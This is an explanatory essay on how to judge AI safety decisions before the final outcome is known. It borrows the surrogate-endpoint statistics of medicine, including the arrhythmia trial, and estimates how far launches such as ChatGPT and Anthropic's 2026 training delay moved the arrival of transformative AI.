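# Judging AI safety decisions before the final outcome is known

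## What it means to score a decision before the outcome is known

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. People in this field have paid for research, lobbied governments, taken jobs at AI companies and founded some of those companies. The technology that worries them most does not exist yet, so they cannot yet know whether these decisions helped. They have only early signs to go on, and these often conflict.

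The founding of Anthropic is an example. Seven people who had left OpenAI started the company in 2021 because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. In July 2026 it came first in the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, but its overall grade was only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic also trains some of the most powerful models in the world, which may push its rivals to hurry. A few months before the index appeared, it narrowed the conditions under which it would hold back a dangerous model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). None of these facts is enough to determine whether founding Anthropic made the world safer.

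### Basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any that came with the Black Death or the two world wars. The definition is still imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that an AI system could outperform people in a wide range of jobs without having an effect obviously "comparable" to the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser also allows that AI might more or less lock in such a change before people had felt most of it, so it could be hard to say when transformative AI arrived.

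The *final outcome* is how the arrival of transformative AI turns out, above all whether there is a catastrophe. A *frontier developer* is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In practice it overlaps with work that makes AI more capable, and much of the dispute about the field's record is about that overlap.

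The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if nobody had made the decision. For the decision to leave OpenAI and found Anthropic, it is a world without Anthropic, where OpenAI might have behaved differently too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the years since he and his colleagues left as "almost a side-by-side experiment" (*The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, The Singju Post), but the two companies react to each other, so OpenAI's actual record doesn't show what it would have done without Anthropic.

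People disagree about what would have happened otherwise. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), a critical history of the field by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, assumed that another frontier company would have taken Anthropic's place and done less good alignment work by the time AI was this capable. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, concedes that the counterfactual is unknown but doubts that anyone else was about to spend millions of dollars training language models. Anthropic may be an improvement on the company that would have replaced it, but if no one else was about to build these models, safety-minded researchers did a good deal to start the race they feared.

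The *sign* of a decision is positive if the decision made the final outcome better than it would otherwise have been, and negative if it made the outcome worse. Because luck also affects the outcome, it is safer to judge the sign by how the decision changed the chances. If a decision cuts the probability of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8, its sign is positive even if the catastrophe happens anyway. Knowing the final outcome is not enough to determine the sign, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the decision.

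A *sign error* is judging a harmful decision to be helpful, or a helpful one to be harmful. It is worse than misjudging how large an effect is. A funder who overestimates a useful project wastes some money, but one who mistakes a harmful project for a helpful one pays for more harm.

Finally, a *proxy* is something that people can measure now and use as evidence about the final outcome. (A proxy that meets stated statistical conditions for standing in for the outcome is a *surrogate*, which is a much higher bar.)

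### Three meanings of "a good decision"

When people call a decision good, they may mean that it was reasonable given the evidence at the time, that it has had good effects so far, or that it improved the final outcome. These judgments can differ widely, as the development of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models as a first step towards better ways of supervising AI. It later became a standard part of making chatbots.

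Whether the work was reasonable at the time depends on what the researchers knew and how they argued, not on what happened afterwards. It made sense to try a simple form of human supervision before more elaborate ones. Ngo is less charitable about the reasoning of those years in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), the sequel to his history. He allows that a related argument, that language models were a safer route to general AI than the alternatives, may have been good reasoning when people made it. But he thinks it much more likely that they were finding excuses for what they already wanted to do.

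We judge a decision's effects so far by what followed it. Ngo holds that training with human feedback was important to ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead. In response, Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that had only learned from examples. This is decent evidence that the method mattered, but the small model had been trained on the preferences of similar raters, which probably made it look better in the comparison.

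Even if the two men agreed on all of that, they would still not know whether the work improved the final outcome. Christiano has also argued that holding the method back would have slowed progress for a while and then led to faster and more abrupt change, once people realised what the models could do. The rush of money after ChatGPT was harmful, but if he is right, it also brought some safety later on. Scoring a decision means judging its sign, that is, whether it made the final outcome better or worse, so a score has to capture this sense of "good". The other two senses can mislead anyone who treats them as substitutes.

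An accurate forecast about AI shows that a person understood the danger, but not how well they acted on that understanding. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, withdrew the scepticism he had felt in 2015 towards people who worried about AI. henryaj replied by comparing them to virologists, who were right that viruses can be extremely dangerous but, in his view, may have caused a pandemic through their research.

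### The level of a proxy and the effect of a decision

Suppose a foundation gave a grant for alignment research some years ago, and the field has grown a great deal since. The growth alone does not show that the grant was a good decision, because much of it might have happened anyway. Some causes of growth have nothing to do with grants. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that AI companies increasingly do the work of making models safe.

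The arithmetic is simple:

growth since the decision = effect of the decision + growth that would have happened anyway

In an invented example, the field had 100 researchers when the foundation made its grant and has 400 now, but it would have reached 390 without the grant. The field grew by 300, and the grant's effect is 10. Anyone can count the 100 and the 400, at least roughly, but the 390 is counterfactual and has to be estimated. Nearly all the difficulty of the first step is in making that estimate.

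A decision can also have a good effect while the outcome it targets gets worse. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. A campaigner who kept them from weakening those commitments further would still have had a good effect. The effect of a decision is even harder to judge when others imitate it. According to *Have we already lost?* (2026), many of the safety policies that other developers adopted after Anthropic's were substantially less strict than Anthropic's. That comparison doesn't show whether those developers would otherwise have written stricter policies, weaker ones or none, which is what matters for judging Anthropic's decision to publish a policy.

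### The candidate proxies

Five proxies are the main candidates. The *timeline shift* is how much a decision hastens or delays transformative AI. The *number of frontier developers* roughly indicates how hard companies have to race and how widely they share power over the technology. *Safety-consciousness* is how much weight a developer gives to preventing catastrophe in its beliefs, commitments and conduct. *Government attention* covers what officials say about advanced AI, what they spend on it and what rules they enact. The *growth of alignment research* is usually measured in people, money or papers.

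For each proxy, we can ask whether the decision changed it and whether that change was good for the final outcome.

The second question is easy to skip because several of these measures sound obviously desirable. More government attention, for example, may not make AI safer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", on the grounds that China would not. An advocate who had helped bring AI to Bessent's attention would have scored well on this measure, but might also have helped speed up the race.

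A single event can also move two proxies in ways that suggest opposite verdicts. Ngo counts the launch of ChatGPT among the most accelerating events in the history of AI. Jamie Bernardi, one of 17 AI safety experts interviewed for Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), thought that OpenAI's existence might be good overall, partly because ChatGPT brought AI into the mainstream and set off a rush of interest among policymakers. They can both be right about the launch's effects, but whether it helped depends on how harmful it is for AI to advance sooner and on what the policymakers do with their interest.

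### A dispute from 2026

Doubts about the field's record date back at least to McLean's interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Five of the 17 people interviewed thought the existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably bad. Adam Gleave said the AI safety community's track record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Five is a minimum, since not every topic came up in every conversation, and McLean chose the group partly for its range of opinion, so the count is not a representative poll.

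Ngo's history made the charge in much more detail. Ngo says Amodei pushed to scale up language models at OpenAI in significant part because he thought this would help alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model. The direct predecessor of ChatGPT was a system for browsing the web, which several people worked on because they saw it as an alignment project. On this account, people who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal to start the race early and speed it up.

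Sam, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check), accepted many of the facts in his reply. He said that he would probably have made Christiano's choices, and that if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change what he does. But he thought the speedup was "far from decisive", because progress on alignment was bound to make AI more useful and so speed it up. He wanted someone to weigh the benefits too. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, they reason in text that people can read and monitor, and they can help with tasks that have no automatic check, including some safety research. He argued that all of this could easily have gone worse.

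Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, and put most of that down to luck. The two questions are useful here because each man has better evidence on one than on the other. Ngo names people, projects and dates, which is some evidence that particular decisions moved AI forward, although a rival might have made the same moves a year or two later. He does not try to show that moving AI forward was bad for the world, and says he is not confident it was. His complaint is that people achieved the opposite of what they said they were aiming for. Sam's list is more relevant to the final outcome, but it mostly describes the state of AI today. To defend alignment research with it, he would have to show how much of that state is due to the research and how much to the way language models happen to work.

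Sam asked for that accounting, and Ngo replied that it would require counterfactuals he does not think people can reliably evaluate. Philosophers call the most general form of this worry *cluelessness*, which means having no adequate grounds for saying whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

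## When a short-term measure can stand in for a final outcome

Doctors often have to judge a treatment before they know how long it will help patients live. They measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size, and use it to infer the effect on survival. The US Food and Drug Administration can grant a drug early approval based on this kind of evidence. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) gives the leukaemia drug Gleevec as a success. The agency first approved it because of its effect on blood counts, and longer studies later found that it improved survival. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes a failure, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The agency approved it because it reduced visible plaque in the brain, but later results showed no effect on how patients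 fared, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

A drug that does nothing is a fairly mild failure compared with one that improves a short-term measure but harms the patient. The second case is the medical version of a sign error, and statisticians have spent more than thirty years working out when it can happen.

### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict rule for using the word "surrogate". A surrogate has to provide a valid test of whether the treatment has any effect on the true outcome. In practice, this means that once we know the surrogate, the outcome is independent of the treatment. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, the condition is

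$$Y \perp T \mid S, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S).$$

If tumour size meets Prentice's condition, two groups of patients with tumours of the same size have the same chances of survival, even if only one group took the drug. A doctor who knew a patient's tumour size could not predict survival any better by also knowing whether the patient took the drug.

For an AI safety decision, S might be the amount of safety research and Y whether a catastrophe is avoided. Prentice's condition would then require two worlds with the same amount of safety research to be equally likely to avoid a catastrophe, even if a funder made a certain grant in only one of them. Most grants probably don't meet this condition, because a grant can also draw people away from other jobs or make a company more confident about releasing its next model, and the amount of safety research doesn't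 measure either effect.

The condition is hard to use even in medicine. A trial may find no leftover effect of the treatment because it was too small to detect one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people who publish trials, describes Prentice's criteria as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

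The condition also allows a treatment to harm many individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where half of the people with a poor surrogate value do well, as do three quarters of those with a good one, whether or not they had the treatment. Prentice's condition therefore holds exactly. The treatment raises the share of people who do well by 3 percentage points, yet 23.5 per cent of people do worse with it than they would have without it. Such harm matters a great deal to a doctor treating a patient, but less for the sign of an AI safety decision, which depends on the overall chance of catastrophe. A decision can have a positive sign even if it causes the catastrophe in some possible futures.

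### The arrhythmia trial

Prentice's condition requires far more than a correlation between surrogate and outcome, and a trial from the late 1980s shows why the difference matters. After a heart attack, many people have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have more of them are more likely to die. Doctors prescribed drugs that could suppress these beats, hoping to prevent sudden deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this worked. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine, while doctors used a portable monitor to see whether the irregular beats became rarer. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase. In 1,727 of them, a drug improved the proxy by suppressing the irregular beats, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to keep taking an active drug or to take a placebo.

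In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the deaths so far. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. In the final count, reported in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent) had died after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
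|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs suppressed irregular beats but more than doubled the rate of death from irregular heart rhythms. Other short-term measures would not have revealed this harm, because fainting, angina, heart failure and further non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. The trial then continued with moricizine alone, and according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the researchers tried to recruit patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias.

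Nobody knows exactly how many people these drugs killed outside the trial. Hsiao and Parast write of thousands of deaths, while Ma and colleagues repeat a figure of more than 50,000 for flecainide alone. The total can't be calculated from the trial alone because it depends on how many people took the drugs and how ill they were.

The correlation that had encouraged doctors was real, but it compared patients who happened to have many irregular beats with patients who had few. Doctors needed to know what would happen if a drug reduced the number. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an individual-level surrogate, which is correlated with the outcome across patients, from a trial-level surrogate, where a treatment's average effect on the surrogate predicts its average effect on the outcome. Anyone judging an AI safety decision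 needs something like the trial-level kind. Even if AI companies with more safety staff turn out to have fewer accidents, a funder can't infer from that what will happen when a grant adds staff.

### The surrogate paradox and its three routes

Statisticians call the pattern in the arrhythmia trial the *surrogate paradox*. Write S¹ and Y¹ for the surrogate and outcome with the treatment, S⁰ and Y⁰ for the same quantities without it, and let higher values be better. The paradox occurs when three things are true together:

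$$E[S^1 - S^0] > 0, \qquad S \text{ and } Y \text{ are positively associated}, \qquad E[Y^1 - Y^0] < 0.$$

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate on average, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the average outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) uses a stricter definition, under which the paradox can occur even when improving the surrogate causes a better outcome and is not just associated with one.

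The statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggested three questions for spotting the danger, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists them for doctors. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that doesn't involve the surrogate? Could the surrogate and outcome be linked only because a third factor affects both (confounding)? And could the people whose surrogate improves with treatment be different from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate?

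A direct harm is the easiest to picture. Suppose a decision adds 2 units of safety research, and each unit cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The same decision makes companies race harder, which adds 3 points:

change in risk = (2 × −1) + 3 = +1 percentage point

If the probability of catastrophe was 10 per cent before the decision, the research lowers it to 8 per cent and the race then raises it to 11 per cent. Someone who counted only the safety research would see an improvement of 2 percentage points and call the decision good. They would be right that the research helped, but the decision raised the overall risk by 1 percentage point.

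A large enough improvement in the proxy can sometimes make up for a direct harm. According to Hsiao and colleagues, medical statisticians use the term *surrogate threshold effect* for the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit, or at least no harm. In the example, the threshold is 3 units of research if the race adds 3 points regardless of the decision's size. But if every unit of research also adds 1.5 points of racing, no amount is enough, and a bigger programme does more damage. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes the same point about cancer drugs. If the risk of lethal side effects grows in proportion to the benefit through the surrogate, a better surrogate may bring no gain in survival. For AI safety, it therefore helps to ask whether the side effects of a kind of work grow as the work does.

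Confounding is harder to notice because the data look reassuring. Suppose cautious AI companies employ 100 safety researchers each and have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while reckless companies employ 20 each and have a 6 per cent chance. Companies with more safety researchers are less dangerous in this example, but the whole difference might be due to cautious managers, who hire safety researchers and are also slow to release dangerous models. Suppose also that ten extra researchers make managers at any company feel safe enough to take slightly bigger risks, which adds 0.2 percentage points to its chance of causing a catastrophe. A funder who pays for those ten hires improves the proxy and makes the company more dangerous. The extra risk-taking causes the harm, and confounding hides it by making it look as if hiring researchers reduces risk.

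Finally, a short-term measure can improve while the final outcome gets worse if a decision helps in one place and does damage in another. Suppose there are nine careful companies with 5 units of safety research each and one reckless company with 3. The careful companies are safe enough that extra research makes no difference to them, but at the reckless one, each unit cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 1 point. A new fellowship scheme raises every careful company to 6 units, partly by hiring people away from the reckless company, which falls to 1. Average research per company rises from 4.8 units to 5.5, but the risk from the reckless company goes up by 2 points, with no reduction in risk elsewhere. Research never does harm in this example, and the scheme affects risk only through research, but total risk still rises because the reckless company loses research it needs while the extra research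 goes to companies that don't need it.

People who are misled by a proxy may never learn how it misled them. In their final report, the arrhythmia researchers could not explain the extra deaths, although they had run a randomised trial and recorded the cause of every death.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Hughes and colleagues give three conditions, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Parast, Cai and Tian. If all three hold, a treatment that improves the surrogate cannot make the outcome worse on average. The short names in the table below are informal, and *a* stands for either 1 (with the decision) or 0 (without it).

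| Condition | In symbols | Question about an AI safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Better proxy, better outcome | $P(Y^a > y \mid S^a = s)$ does not fall as $s$ rises | Does a higher value of the proxy go with a safer outcome (or at least never a more dangerous one) over its whole range? |
| No losses in the proxy | $P(S^1 > s) \ge P(S^0 > s)$ for every $s$ | Did the decision make high values of the proxy at least as likely at every level, and not just raise the average? |
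| No hidden harm | $P(Y^1 > y \mid S^1 = s) \ge P(Y^0 > y \mid S^0 = s)$ for every $s$ | At the same value of the proxy, is the world with the decision at least as safe as the world without it? |

These conditions are enough because we can split the decision's effect on the outcome into two parts. The first is the effect of changing the proxy to the values the decision would produce, with everything else left as it would be without the decision. Those values are at least as good as before, and better values go with better outcomes, so this change cannot make the outcome worse. The second part is the effect of everything else the decision does. If there is no hidden harm at any value of the proxy, this part cannot make the outcome worse either.

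Government attention may well fail the first condition. A little attention from officials might lead to safety rules, while a great deal might lead them to see AI as a contest their country has to win. If so, attention beyond some level would be associated with more danger, and a decision that pushed attention past that level could do harm even if it had no side effects.

The fellowship scheme fails the condition on losses in the proxy. All ten companies had more than 2 units of research beforehand, but only nine did afterwards. An average would not show this, so anyone who uses the growth of safety research as a proxy should also look at where the research takes place.

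Hidden harm is the hardest to rule out. The decision in the 2-unit example fails this condition because it adds 3 points of risk from racing at any given amount of research. The decision to fund ten researchers at a reckless company also fails, though less obviously. That company now employs 30 safety researchers, but a company that chose to hire 30 without outside money is probably run by more careful people, so the two have the same proxy value but different levels of risk. In practice, checking this condition means listing everything else a decision might do, and the list can include only the effects its writer thinks of.

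A decision can break these conditions and still be good. If the race in the 2-unit example added 1 point instead of 3, there would still be a hidden harm, but the total risk would fall by 1 point. A failed condition is therefore a reason to estimate the size of the harm before judging the decision.

These conditions are also harder to apply to AI than to medicine. In a medical trial, the probabilities are proportions of patients, which researchers can count. For a decision that affects the whole world once, the probabilities describe how likely different futures are, and researchers have to estimate them.

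### Testing the conditions and moving to a new setting

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* offered conditions that researchers can test with observed data. More recently, statisticians have developed tests for the three conditions above. Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers can run such tests only in a study that measured the final outcome. Such a study already shows whether the treatment helped, so researchers don't need the surrogate there. They need it in later studies that lack the final outcome, where the conditions may no longer hold.

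They ask how different the new study would have to be for the paradox to appear. They use the old study to draw two curves that link the surrogate to the outcome, one for treated patients and one for untreated patients. A computer then randomly varies these curves, within limits, to produce hundreds of versions of the link that might hold in the new study. For each version, they use the new study's surrogate values to calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome. The share of versions in which the effect is harmful is called the *resilience probability*, so despite the name, a lower number is better.

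They tried this on two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. The surrogate was the change in a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The older trial had measured both in 830 patients. The newer one, with 352 patients, had only the cell counts available. They estimated a 1.4 per cent probability that the three-drug treatment was worse for the outcome, but this depended on how far they had chosen to let the curves bend. When they allowed much larger changes, the probability rose above 10 per cent. With only one earlier study, they could not tell from the data which choice was realistic.

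Comparing several earlier studies gives some idea of how much the link between the surrogate and the outcome varies. Hsiao and Parast used this approach on data from schizophrenia trials that compared risperidone and haloperidol, treating each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate small study. The surrogate was improvement on an 18-item symptom scale, and the outcome was improvement on a longer 30-item scale. They then set aside two psychiatrists as test cases. For the first, risperidone had done better than haloperidol on the short scale but worse on the long one, which is the paradox. For the second, it had done better on both. The method estimated the probability of harm at 0.15 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

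Hsiao and Parast take this as a sign that the method can tell such cases apart. The two estimates are in the right order, but the evidence is weak because their standard errors, 0.345 and 0.308, are each more than twice the gap between them. In the case where the treatment did worse on the long scale, someone who saw a 15 per cent chance of harm would probably still have gone ahead with it.

The simulations are more informative because the right answers were known in advance. In one set-up, the true probability of the paradox was 7.8 per cent. A version of the method that could fit flexible curves gave an average estimate of 8.2 per cent, while one that assumed straight lines gave 83.8 per cent. Both versions used the same data, so almost all of the gap came from the assumption about the shape of the link. In another set-up, the link was a straight line, but the paradox was still more likely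 than not in the new study because its patients had a different range of surrogate values from patients in the earlier studies.

Hughes and colleagues also use many trials, but they look for surrogates that work in most of them. In each trial, they estimate how likely a treated person is to score higher than an untreated one, first on the surrogate and then on the outcome. The closer these two probabilities are, the better the surrogate. They also recommend calculating a range for how large the gap might be in a similar new trial, because an average over past trials can hide a lot of variation. In flu vaccine studies, they looked for patterns of gene activity that could stand in for the later antibody response. They combined the best candidates into a single score, much as economists combine short-term measures into a *surrogate index*.

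*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that no patient is ever both treated and untreated, so even a perfect trial cannot show how a person's result with the drug relates to the result they would have had without it. Other methods often make a convenient assumption about this relationship. Liu and colleagues consider a range of possible relationships and rate the surrogate by how well it does in the worst of them. If the data are compatible with the surrogate pointing the wrong way, the rating shrinks towards zero, which in effect is a recommendation not to use it. Because the method is this cautious, a useful surrogate can also get a low rating.

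Liu and colleagues can also apply a surrogate to a different population if they know characteristics such as people's ages and medical histories. They assume that people with the same characteristics would respond in the same way in both populations, so that only the mix of people differs. This is plausible for their example, where the change in patients' kidney function over 18 months stands in for the change over two years. In the other recent examples, too, the surrogate is medically close to the outcome, and the outcome arrives within months.

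Safety research and catastrophe are much further apart. Nobody has past outcomes from transformative AI with which to draw the first curve, and the link between research and risk could change as AI systems become more capable. People can still vary their assumptions to see when a decision goes from helping to doing harm. In the 2-unit example, the decision does harm if the race adds more than 2 points of risk. A person who thinks that any figure from 0 to 4 points is equally likely should put the chance of harm at 50 per cent. Better data on safety research would not change that number, because all the uncertainty is about the race.

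## How far a decision moved the date of transformative AI

To judge the charge that people who wanted to make AI safe brought transformative AI closer, we need to estimate the *timeline shift* that their decisions caused:

timeline shift = arrival date with the decision − arrival date without it

If a decision moves the arrival of transformative AI from March 2034 to January 2034, the shift is minus two months. A positive shift is a delay, which may or may not be good. Nobody knows either date yet, and people will always have to estimate when transformative AI would have arrived without the decision.

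### Release, capability and transformative AI

A decision can move three different dates. The first is the *release* date, when a company lets the public use a system. The second is the *capability* date, when some developer first has a system that can do a certain thing, even if nobody outside the company knows. The third is the date transformative AI arrives. People often infer a shift in the third date from one that is easier to see, such as the date of a product launch.

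A decision can move a product's release date and the date of transformative AI by very different amounts. OpenAI built ChatGPT from technology it already had. If it had launched ChatGPT three months later, its own researchers would still have had the same technology to work with in the meantime. Google's language model PaLM was probably the most powerful in the world for a while, and Google did not turn it into a product. Delaying a release can therefore leave capabilities unchanged, and its effect on the date of transformative AI depends on how the release affects investment, hiring and competition.

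### Can a small head start grow?

Some critics of ChatGPT's launch think that if it came N months early, transformative AI will come at least N months early. The launch brought money and talented people into AI sooner, raised demand for chips, and gave researchers better AI tools for building the next generation. These effects add to each other, so the head start might grow over time.

Defenders of ChatGPT's launch reply that nearly all of this would have happened anyway. OpenAI would have continued its research while holding the product back. GPT-4, released a few months later, would have been just as impressive and could have earned just as much. The companies that mattered most in those months already had enough money to go about as fast as they could. Without the launch, officials would also have noticed AI later, so any rules that slow it down might have come later.

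When progress compounds, an early start produces a growing lead, but the head start itself does not get longer. Suppose two people each invest £1,000 at the same rate of return, one three months before the other. The gap between their savings grows every year, but the early investor still reaches any given amount three months sooner. A launch can therefore move the date of transformative AI by more than the original head start only if it also changes the rate of progress.

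We can work out roughly what each side needs to believe. Suppose that 60 months of work remain at the old pace, and that a wave of investment makes the work go 1.5 times as fast. If the wave was coming anyway and a launch brings it forward by three months, researchers do 4.5 months' worth of work in those three months instead of 3. The extra 1.5 months' worth would have taken one month at the new pace, so transformative AI arrives one month sooner. More generally, if a launch brings forward by N months a wave that multiplies the pace by m,

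months gained = N × (1 − 1/m)

This is always less than N. But if nobody else would ever have started the wave, the launch cuts the remaining work from 60 months to 40 and brings transformative AI forward by 20 months.

The dispute over how far ChatGPT's launch moved the date of transformative AI is mostly about what sets off investment. If investors respond to how capable the best public AI is, the launch date hardly mattered, because GPT-4 would soon have drawn them in. If excitement takes a fixed time to turn into data centres and trained staff, an earlier launch makes everything that follows happen earlier. One defender of the launch guessed that the truth was somewhere in between, which seems right but leaves a wide range of possible shifts in the date.

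### Guesses about the past

The larger estimates are about earlier decisions. One critic of OpenAI guessed that the company had brought forward ChatGPT-like AI by "3 to 7 years", compared with a world in which it had neither scaled up its language model GPT-2 into the much larger GPT-3 nor invested in training with human feedback. Few organisations could have tried these things, and fewer still would have done so soon. The critic said they had eyeballed the figure and asked for better estimates.

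This is an estimate of a capability shift, but the critic then treated it as 3 to 7 years lost before transformative AI. That step needs its own argument, which the critic made by describing two simplified worlds. In one, the price of computing power alone determines when transformative AI arrives, so OpenAI made chatbots arrive sooner without changing that date. In the other, progress is a series of ideas that people have to find roughly in order, so finding one sooner brings forward all the rest. The critic thought the real world was closer to the second.

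GPT-3 doesn't fit that view well, because it was largely a bigger version of GPT-2, and more organisations could have afforded to build a similar model as chips became cheaper. This suggests that GPT-3 moved the date of the capability by an amount near the lower end of the range, and the date of transformative AI by even less.

Someone else in the same discussion thought that Google and others were only about six months away from releasing products like ChatGPT. A person could accept both this estimate and the 3 to 7 years, because the six months assumes that OpenAI had already shown that large language models worked and that several companies had built them, while the 3 to 7 years assumes that OpenAI never made that bet.

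Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, considered a wider set of decisions. He thought that people and ideas from AI alignment and neighbouring communities had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had a "quite large" effect on when advanced AI would arrive, though he was unsure. He put the chance that the effect was more than a decade at about 3 per cent. Another person in the discussion guessed around five years. The main argument for an upper limit on the effect was that chips kept getting cheaper, so someone would have tried the experiments of the early 2020s within ten years or so.

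The person who had questioned Habryka thought the safety movement had changed the start date of serious work on general AI much more than the end date. Even if the movement gave the field a ten-year head start, they expected a world without it to reach the same point less than four years later. Video game sales would still have paid for powerful chips, and latecomers with better hardware could have made the easy discoveries quickly. This estimate assumes that progress has depended more on hardware and trial and error than on a long series of hard ideas.

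Another reply listed researchers who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis. This is a good reason to think the research would have continued, but a weaker reason to think anyone would have funded it on the same scale. One argument against the safety movement is that it made expensive attempts at general AI look respectable to investors.

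David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI risk, instead wrote an imagined history in which nobody worried about advanced AI and none of the three companies existed. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs develop language models as dull business software, which spreads through back offices worldwide in 2025. Hobbyists find that much larger models trained on more data work much better, and the big firms quietly copy them. By the start of 2027, companies are spending billions of dollars on training and have almost caught up with the real world, but they are much less concerned about safety. If this story is right, the safety movement made AI come sooner at first but hardly changed the final date.

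Manheim said that none of this was evidence, but the story is useful because it shows what would have to be true for latecomers to catch up. He imagines that ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic, so the industry can produce AI chips in huge numbers when demand takes off. Without that licensing, the latecomers would probably have had to wait for factories, and the safety movement would have brought transformative AI forward by more.

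All these guesses depend on who else would have acted, and that may have changed over time. Some people in the field think that safety researchers sped AI up a great deal when hardly anyone else took general AI seriously, but that one more person makes little difference now that every large AI company is trying to build it. Others reply that most newcomers are following a fashion, while the people who think hardest about where AI is going still open up new directions for everyone else. If the first view is right, we could learn little about a decision in 2026 from even a correct estimate for a similar decision made in 2015.

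### The training delay of 2026

A recent slowdown at Anthropic is easier to study, because we know how long it was meant to last and forecasters modelled it almost at once. In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait longer if necessary, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of text.

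Dario Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thought this was a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because Amodei was describing how much the delay sets a company back against its competitors, and Lifland was estimating how much it postpones dangerous capabilities.

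The six-week delay moves the date of transformative AI by only a few days, mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff could keep looking for better training methods, running smaller experiments and using existing models to help them. When the large training run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found since November. The company loses the extra progress it would have made by having the new model earlier. If research ran 5 to 7 per cent slower for 42 days and then returned to its normal speed, the loss would be 2 to 3 days.

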